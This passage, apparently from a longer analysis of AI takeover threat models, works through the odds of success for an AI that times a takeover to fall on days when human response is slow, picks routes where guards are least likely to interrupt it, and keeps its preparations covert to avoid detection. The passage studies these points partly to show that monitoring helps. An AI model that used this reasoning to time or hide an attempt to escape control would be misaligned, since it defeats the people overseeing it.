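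Choosing when to act can greatly raise an AI's chance of success. Suppose people can usually respond to a takeover attempt within 10 days, but each day has a 10% chance of being a bad day, for instance because of a holiday or another crisis, when they would need 30. A takeover that needs 20 days succeeds 10% of the time if the AI picks its starting day at random. An AI that recognises bad days can wait for one. If people have a 1% chance of discovering it on each day that it waits, it has about a 92% chance of reaching a bad day first. With a 10% daily chance of discovery, this falls to about 53%. Monitoring therefore helps even when it seldom catches anything, because it makes waiting riskier.

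ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a University of Michigan model of when hackers should strike. The model weighs the benefit of waiting until the stakes are high against the risk of losing the means of attack in the meantime. An AI could also choose its route. Sandia's training tool, *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, looks for the routes on which guards are least likely to interrupt an intruder. Defenders who calculate *R* for the attack they expect may be calculating it for a route the AI won't take.

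The six-hour row of the table is especially easy to misread because the AI could also be detected during the covert phase. The window is six hours only if the preparations left no detectable trace. If six months of preparation left traces, the window was six months, even if the open attack took an afternoon.

The AI's overall chance of success is therefore an average of the two rows, weighted by how likely its preparations are to leave no trace. If that likelihood is 60%, and the AI succeeds 43% of the time when its preparations do leave traces, as in the table, it would succeed about 77% of the time overall. If the likelihood is only 10%, this drops to 49%. Nobody has measured how likely an AI's preparations are to leave no trace, and a takeover that needs factories, money and human helpers would probably leave some. An AI that is exposed might also attack before it is ready, with a plan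 that takes longer in the open than the one it had prepared.
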